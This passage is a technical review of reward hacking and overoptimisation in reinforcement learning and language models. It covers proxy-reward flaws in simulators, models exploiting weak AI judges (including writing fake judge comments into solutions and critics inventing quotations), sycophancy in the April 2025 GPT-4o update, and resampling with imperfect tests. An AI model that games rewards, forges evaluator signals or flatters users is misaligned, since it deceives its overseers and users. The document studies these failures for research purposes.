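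Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws into three kinds:

- **Misweighting.** The proxy counts the right things but gives them the wrong importance.
- **Ontological.** The proxy uses different quantities to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time.
- **Scope.** The proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

They then increased the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulator.

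| Simulator | Kind of flaw | What the proxy did | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalised acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalised lane changes too little | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Ontological | Used average speed instead of commute time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Scope | Measured speed only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
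| Epidemic | Misweighting | Penalised harm to health too little | No |
| Epidemic | Ontological | Ignored political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Penalised jerky movement too little | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Penalised shooting | No |
| Diabetes | Ontological | Used health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. It fell with only one of the four misweighted proxies, compared with four of the other five. This is plausible because a misweighted proxy still includes everything that matters. But the researchers designed these flaws, so the table can't be used to estimate how often flawed rewards do harm in practice.

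### The car that would not merge

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars joining a highway from an on-ramp. The true objective includes a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed instead. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

An example with invented numbers shows how stopping on the ramp can raise the proxy reward, which is average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 28 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 and the average is 28.6, so stopping earns a higher proxy reward. Over three kilometres, merging gives everyone a commute of 107 seconds. Stopping cuts that to 100 seconds for 20 drivers, but if the last one is stuck for an hour, the average commute is 267 seconds.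 Stopping raises the average speed only because highway cars greatly outnumber the cars on the ramp. With these speeds and one car on the ramp, there must be at least 15 cars on the highway.

A designer can look for such a flaw by checking whether the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together, but this check can miss reward hacking. Pan's team measured the correlation over 30 test runs per agent, once very early in training and once at the agent's best proxy score. It was positive for nearly every proxy they checked, including some that led to reward hacking, and negative only for this merging task. The check has some value, since the most strongly correlated pairs showed no hacking. But it covers only what the agent already does, so test runs of an agent that has never parked on the ramp provide no data about parking there.

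### How bad were the bad cases?

Two of the five harmful cases depend on a debatable choice of true objective. In the epidemic simulator, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which many people would call good policy. Pan and colleagues scored this policy as worse because restrictions without visible illness might cause public unrest.

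In the diabetes simulator, the larger network lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger network's treatment cost more overall, but a patient who cared mainly about health would still prefer it. Both cases show agents neglecting something their reward left out, but they are weaker evidence of harm than the stranded car.

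One of the Riverraid proxies did no harm because it encouraged a skill that the true objective also rewarded. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the game gives points for destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less but steered better, so they survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting or scoring.

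### Other ways to add capability

Pan's team also tried three other ways of making agents more capable, each in one simulator:

- **Longer training.** On the misweighted Riverraid proxy, the true reward first rose and then fell as training continued. Larger networks had done no harm on this proxy, so a reward that passes a test with bigger models may still fail with longer training.
- **Finer control.** In traffic, the team rounded the agent's chosen accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.
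- **Better information.** In the epidemic simulator, more random testing gave the agent a better picture of infections. The proxy reward stayed similar and the true reward fell slightly.

The last two results are less clear examples of reward hacking, because the agents lost true reward without gaining much on the proxy.

### Sudden changes are hard to predict

The abrupt drops matter because developers use trends in small models to predict how large ones will behave. Someone who had seen only the smaller traffic networks would have expected larger ones to handle merging more smoothly. But the networks were tiny. The one Pan's team used as a trusted reference for the merging task had a single layer of four units. Their results are therefore weak evidence of where such a change might occur in a language model.

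*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports something similar in language models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model hacked its reward at a rate of only 8%, and substantial hacking appeared only in models that could also explain, when asked, how to exploit the scoring. But better understanding did not always lead to more hacking. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the most understanding of such exploits in its comparison group, yet hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models.

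Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect a misbehaving agent without access to the true reward. Their detectors compared an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent and flagged large differences. Across 74 agents and five tasks, each of the three detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. A more capable agent may choose differently because it is exploiting the misspecified reward or because it is better at the task, and the size of the difference doesn't distinguish the two cases.

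### Larger vision-language models hacked less

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones.

The poor reward looked only for refusal phrases. On a risky question, it gave 3 points for refusing and −3 for answering. On a harmless one, it gave 1.5 for answering and −1.5 for refusing. It also made small adjustments for length and repetition. Without these adjustments, refusing has the higher expected score whenever the chance that a question is risky is above one in three. In the main training set, 36% of questions were risky. A model that could not tell the two kinds apart would average +0.12 by refusing everything and −0.12 by answering everything. A model that could always tell them apart would average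 +2.04.

The better reward changed these points and also gave credit for words that appeared in a reference answer. A much larger Qwen model judged the responses. It labelled them as hacking if, for example, they refused needlessly or ignored the question. It also scored each response from 0 to 10 against one that the model being tested gave before reinforcement learning.

| Parameters | Hacking, poor reward | Hacking, better reward | Average change in quality, better reward | Responses that got worse, better reward |
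|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

Larger models hacked less under both rewards, but training on the poor reward still made the largest model worse. Average quality fell by 0.98 points at 2 billion parameters and by 0.64 at 32 billion, where 54.9% of responses were worse than before training.

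The reward formula may explain this. Any answer to a harmless question gets full marks if it avoids the refusal phrases, minus 0.01 points per word, so a short, empty answer scores higher than a long, helpful one. A larger model may be better at recognising harmless questions, but the reward still doesn't measure how good its answers are.

The results come from one family of models, which also includes the judge. The main test set had 320 questions, so the drop in hacking from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters under the poor reward amounts to two or three responses. The improvement from 2 billion to 8 billion is much more convincing.

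### Three model sizes against the same weak judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that larger models gave better answers but exploited their judge at about the same rate as smaller ones. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as naming a particular symptom. A weak AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but was not used in training.

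Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the weak judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected. If the new credits are worth 10 points and all three members reject credits worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40%.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 39% to 65% during training. The two larger models also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The panel gave them higher scores, so the extra size improved their answers, but it did not make their new credits more likely to be genuine.

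A better judge made much more difference. When the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% of medical criteria, compared with 83% for the weaker judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the score of the model trained with the weaker judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score reached 0.316. Each setting had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

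### A signal for when to stop

The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had peaked, so they gave no warning. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge, the self-internalisation gap. It measures how closely a model's ordinary answers resemble the ones it writes with the rubric in front of it:

1. Show the model each test question together with its rubric and sample ten answers.
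2. Calculate the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of those answers while it can see the rubric.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same answers.
4. Subtract the average from step 2 from the average in step 3.

Suppose the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap of −0.4 means that hiding the rubric lowers the typical token's probability by about a third. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.7, the gap narrows to −0.2, and the model has learned to write more as if it could see the rubric. Training should stop when the gap is closest to zero.

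| Parameters | Step where the gap was closest to zero | Step where the panel's score peaked | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 250 | 250 | 475 |
| 14 billion | 200 | 200 | 450 |
| 32 billion | 325 | 400 | 400 |

Stopping at the step in the second column would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel score on a 100-point scale. Choosing the step with the highest training reward would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The gain in quality is small, but stopping early would also have avoided about half of the training for the two smaller models. In practice it would avoid less, because a developer has to train past the peak to recognise it.

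The self-internalisation gap can't reveal a flaw in the rubric itself. After the 7-billion-parameter model had trained with the stronger judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. The gap kept improving in this run because the model was learning to follow the rubric.

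### Whether the task or the loophole gets easier

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Pan and colleagues asked whether larger networks earned a lower true reward. By that standard, Mahmoud's larger models did better, because the panel gave them higher scores. The starting points also differ, since Pan's agents learned their behaviour from the flawed reward, whereas the language models could already answer questions and were penalised for drifting from their original behaviour.

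The rest may depend on whether extra capability makes the honest solution or the loophole easier to reach. Any of Yao's models could refuse a question, but telling harmless questions from risky ones takes skill, so extra size mainly helped with the honest solution. Parking a car is also easy, but learning that it raises the reward may be harder, because the benefit appears in the speeds of other cars. That could be why only larger networks parked, though Pan's team did not test this explanation. Mahmoud's weak judge often gave credit for meeting half of a criterion or for mentioning the right topic, which models of any size can do.

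Another of Yao's experiments fits this account. The reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, whatever the question, and at most 1 point for anything else, so exploiting it took no skill. The hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% at every model size tested under GRPO, and between 67% and 68% under RLOO, a similar algorithm. Under DAPO, it fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion, so the training algorithm also matters.

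*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested the difficulty of the honest task directly. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with AI judges that sometimes accepted empty answers, such as a lone bracket. The model almost never wrote these unprompted, so the team first taught it to produce them occasionally. They then multiplied how often the model wrote each kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where cheating took hold, the model began with the kind that had the highest product. A trick that the model tries 1% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time would therefore take hold before one that the model tries 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time.

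Cheating took hold on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time, but not on easy ones, which it solved 76% of the time. Group-based training explains much of this difference because it gives rare successes more weight, and an accepted cheat is often the only success in its group on a hard problem. A cheat's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one. A more capable model finds some hard problems easy, which makes cheating less worthwhile, but it may also try more tricks. Lyu and colleagues did not vary the model's size to see which effect is larger.

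Making the loophole harder to find also reduces cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played the word game Wordle on a computer that also held a file with the solution, and they cheated less the more deeply the researchers hid the file. Two of the five models opened it every time when it was in plain view but never when it was even slightly hidden. Hiding a loophole may protect only against models that cannot yet find it, so a developer would need to repeat the test with each more capable model.

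The judge can matter more than the size of the model it trains. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school maths problems, using AI judges without access to the correct answers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 9% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 61% to 43% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, neither model's accuracy changed much. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones were exploited less by the end of training. Wang found no clear sign that the difference in ability between model and judge determined how quickly this exploitation developed, but two small models are not enough to rule it out.

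Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger coding models showed smaller but still noticeable signs of reward hacking. Such models differ in training and design as well as size, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not infer a general effect of scale from their hacking rates. Even in a controlled comparison, the result can depend on when in training the models are compared. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the largest model reached the highest peak in quality but began to decline around step 130, while the next largest kept improving until about step 320.

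## Optimising against a learned reward model

When no program can check an answer, developers often train another model to score it. This reward model learns from people's choices between answers, and its scores guide reinforcement learning or search. But the scores only approximate how people would judge a new answer. Optimising against them usually improves the answers at first but can later make them worse.

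### From comparisons to scores

To collect training data, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. A copy of a language model, modified to output a single number instead of text, then learns from thousands of these choices. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the usual formula, which assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

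where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding 5 to both scores would change nothing, so a score means something only next to other scores for the same prompt.

Human annotators' choices between answers are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%. The paper's reward models picked the preferred answer in 60 to 75% of comparisons kept out of training.

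### Best-of-n and KL divergence

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Researchers describe the effect of both best-of-n and reinforcement learning with KL divergence, a measure of how far the new outputs have moved from those of the starting policy:

KL = the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's outputs

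Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of output y under the new and starting policies, and log is the natural logarithm. KL is zero if the two policies are identical. If the new policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave 1% of the time, KL is log 100, or about 4.6.

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n, provided no two answers tie. An answer that outscores a share u of the starting policy's answers becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely to be returned. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives

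KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This grows slowly, from 1.4 at n = 10 to 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000.

### How the true score rises and falls

In their overoptimisation experiment, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the judge because human judgments would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

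With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score, R:

- **Best-of-n:** R = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first. The constant β sets how fast the gains shrink as the outputs move away from those on which the proxy was reliable. Each peak is where the slope of the curve is zero:

- For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd. The peak is at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).
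- For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = β·e^(α/β − 1).

Going to twice the peak's d wipes out the entire gain under best-of-n. Under reinforcement learning it leaves 61%, whatever the constants.

The table below uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, in the best-of-n formula.

| Answers generated, n | KL divergence | Gain in true score |
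|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 |

In this example, generating ten answers gives most of the possible gain, and going somewhat past the peak does little harm. But it wastes compute, since generating 1,000 answers takes about seven times as much as generating 147 and gives a slightly worse result.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training. The team also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, and developers normally see only that score, not the gold score.

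KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy for the same improvement, and it overoptimised only at a larger KL. The methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

### What moved the peak

**Reward-model size.** Larger proxies gave higher peaks, and the constants changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, α stayed the same at every size and only β fell as the proxy grew. A lower β makes further optimisation worthwhile, though getting the benefit can take a lot of compute. In the invented example, halving β would double the best possible gain to 2.0, but reaching it would take 24 million answers per prompt.

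Training on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help.

**Policy size.** A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a better gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. These results resemble Mahmoud and colleagues' later results with medical questions, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

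Recipes that penalise drift often reduce the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence. In these experiments, the penalty limited how far the policy moved, as early stopping would, but did not improve the gold score at any given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The gold model also makes the experiment tidier than real training, because it gives consistent labels and has the same architecture as the proxies. People can be fooled, as in an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, where a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The gold score cannot capture this kind of human error.

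The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines for DPO and related methods at high KL.

### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and train a fresh reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, every stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

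R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd·log k. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further stage adds less. The calculation assumes that α and β are the same at every stage, which the team did not test. The survey also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

Training a reward model to resist known exploits may just lead the policy to new ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers listed the exploits a policy had used and trained a new reward model to resist them. Performance on a separate test again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the exploits were new.

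### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

They derived it from a simplified model in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. No policy can then gain more than

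σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof sets two separate limits on the gain.

- **Limited divergence.** A policy that chooses without any information about rewards gains nothing on average. Shifting its choices by a divergence of K raises the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. The smallest value of this expression, at t = √(2K)/σ, is σ·√(2K).
- **Limited data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. The policy knows nothing about any other answer. Even if it knew the exact reward of those 2pM, it could do no better than choose the best one, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly. The best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

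Aouad and colleagues describe one way to use the comparisons that gets a policy close to this limit. With 5,000 comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among 100 answers and rank them all. In general, M comparisons are enough to rank about √(2M) answers. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so when M is large, the gain falls short of the limit by a factor of at most about √2. The same law holds with noisy labels, but averaging out the noise may take more comparisons.

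The law implies steeply diminishing returns to data. If p is 1 and K is not the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 25%. Another hundredfold increase, to 30 million, adds 17%. If K is already the smaller of the two quantities, more comparisons do not raise the achievable gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then searched up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy, they compared four formulas by R², where 1 is a perfect fit.

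| Peak gain assumed to grow with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or its square root. It separates the top two formulas, log M and √(log M), much less well. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. √(log M) was the better fit for the two larger proxies, which were trained on clean labels. Every fit included an adjustable starting value that is not part of the theory.

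The theory also suggests that the KL budget, K, should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n, KL is close to log n − 1, so under this rule the number of answers searched, n, should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, M.

But the rule does not give a value for K, since nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. The experiments did not test it directly, because the team found the best n by looking at the gold scores. They reused sampled answers and did not train any policies, and their gold rewards were visibly not normally distributed for the four prompts they examined. The law also describes the best possible use of the comparisons, so it levels off where a real proxy may lead to a decline.

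### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, one may score an answer too highly while the others do not. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

For example, suppose answer A gets 1 from all five models, while answer B gets 6 from one and 0 from the others. B has the higher average, 1.2 against 1. Ranking by the lowest score favours A, 1 against 0. Subtracting half the variance from the average also favours A, which stays at 1 while B falls to about −1.7.

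The experiments used a gold model, as Gao's team had, but with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but averaging the reward models' scores led to it when labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty prevented it without noticeably lowering the final score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which did lower the score noticeably.

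Eisenstein and colleagues, who used real human preferences, were less optimistic. They found that copies of one pretrained model tend to share its errors, so they also pretrained five models from scratch with different seeds. On a summarisation task, they used a larger reward model to compare best-of-n summaries with the original model's. The best-of-n summaries scored higher 85.3% of the time when one reward model chose them, 87.3% when five copies of one pretrained model did, and 90% when five separately pretrained models did.

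Even the separately pretrained models made some of the same mistakes. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were in list form, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. When models were trained for summary quality, their summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy led to shorter summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer details to get wrong.

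Disagreement between judges can reveal errors that only some of them make but, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, not errors they all share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four language models from different developers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, still rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. The experiment doesn't show how a more cautious rule than averaging would have done.

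### Marking down unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic scoring lowers an answer's score when the reward model is likely to be unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this by training a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network's predictions are poor on unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward.

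They trained the second network on GSM8K and tested it on best-of-n with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows accuracy at n = 512, with each method's best accuracy at any n in brackets. BigBench-Hard is a set of varied reasoning tasks.

| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
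| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, the pessimism penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two datasets, the best choice was to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical answer. The penalty protected against a bad reward model there but could not improve it.

Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and not in the required format, while the penalty favoured a short, correct answer in that format. A strong penalty could also reject an unusually good answer because it is unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method that kept the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the original. That method prevented the decline, but rarely beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

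### Adding a critic

A language model can also act as the judge, without special training on comparisons. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard maths problems using a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge voted eight times on whether each final answer was right, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

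With no critic, the model soon learned to manipulate the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It wrote fake comments from the judge into its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of solutions contained them.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution before the judge voted. If the solution earned a reward of 0.75, the critic earned 0.25. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, which helps a developer who has no correct answers to use in deciding when to stop.

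In early runs, the critic's arguments grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words, which stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply improved accuracy with this weaker judge, though the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

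Debate took more training steps to reach its peak. The team quartered the learning rate for stability and used only about half of each batch to train the solver. All the results come from maths, where errors are fairly easy to point out. Kenton and colleagues expect that on subjective questions a judge will have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

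A misspecified reward also affected ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

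OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, but users can also prefer answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

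Before launch, the update generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly on those ratings should do well in such a trial even if it has learned to flatter, so the result was weak evidence that the new reward was sound.

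This case is weaker evidence about compute than the controlled experiments because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no training curves. Outsiders therefore cannot isolate the effect of the ratings or tell whether a shorter run would have avoided the problem. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

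## Repeated sampling checked by imperfect tests

Developers can also use extra compute after training by having a model attempt the same problem many times. The system samples answers until a verifier, such as a set of unit tests, accepts one, and returns that answer instead of ranking the answers with a reward model. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, more attempts can only help. If it sometimes does, its mistakes limit accuracy however many attempts the model makes.

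### What many attempts can find

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues reported the most encouraging early results in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They measured coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct.

| Problems | Model | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (real software issues) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |
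| CodeContests (competitive programming) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| MATH (competition-style maths) | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |

The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost less than single attempts with GPT-4o (about $11 versus $39) and solved more of the issues (29.6% versus 24%). The Pythia result probably includes lucky guesses, because a maths attempt counted as correct if its final answer was right. Repetition also needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

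Coverage c often followed a simple formula in the number of attempts, k:

c ≈ e^(a·k^b)

Both constants are negative, so coverage climbs towards 100% more and more slowly. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite figures gives 32% at 10 attempts and about 50% at 100. Growth is slow because problems differ in difficulty. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets an average of 27% of its attempts right across 128 MATH problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would cover 96% of them. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

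High coverage is useful only if the system can identify a correct attempt. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the best result from majority voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Tests can pick the answer to a programming problem, but they can be faulty too. Brown et al. found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same code, though excluding those problems barely changed the results. In CodeContests, the tests rejected supposedly correct solutions to 35 of the 122 problems they could check. Accepting a bad answer is more serious than rejecting a good one, which usually just means the system needs more attempts. Wrongly accepted answers could not be detected in these coding results, because the same tests both picked the answers and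 scored them.

### The limit set by false positives

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks, as the verifier for picking programs. They used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to each collection, to judge whether those programs were correct. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

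Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are right and pass the tests, 5% are wrong but pass, and the tests reject the rest. Of every 15 answers that pass, 10 are right, so unlimited sampling reaches 67%. In general, if a is the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all, the chance of returning a right answer within N attempts is

S = (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and a/s is the chance that a passing answer is right. Only the second factor depends on N.

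| Attempts | At least one is right | The returned answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% |
| 10 | 65% | 54% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |
| 50 | 99% | 67% |

With 50 attempts, the model almost always produces at least one right answer, but the system still returns a wrong one a third of the time. A stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first try will always do better. A verifier like this could still be useful in training, but at run time its false positives go directly to the user.

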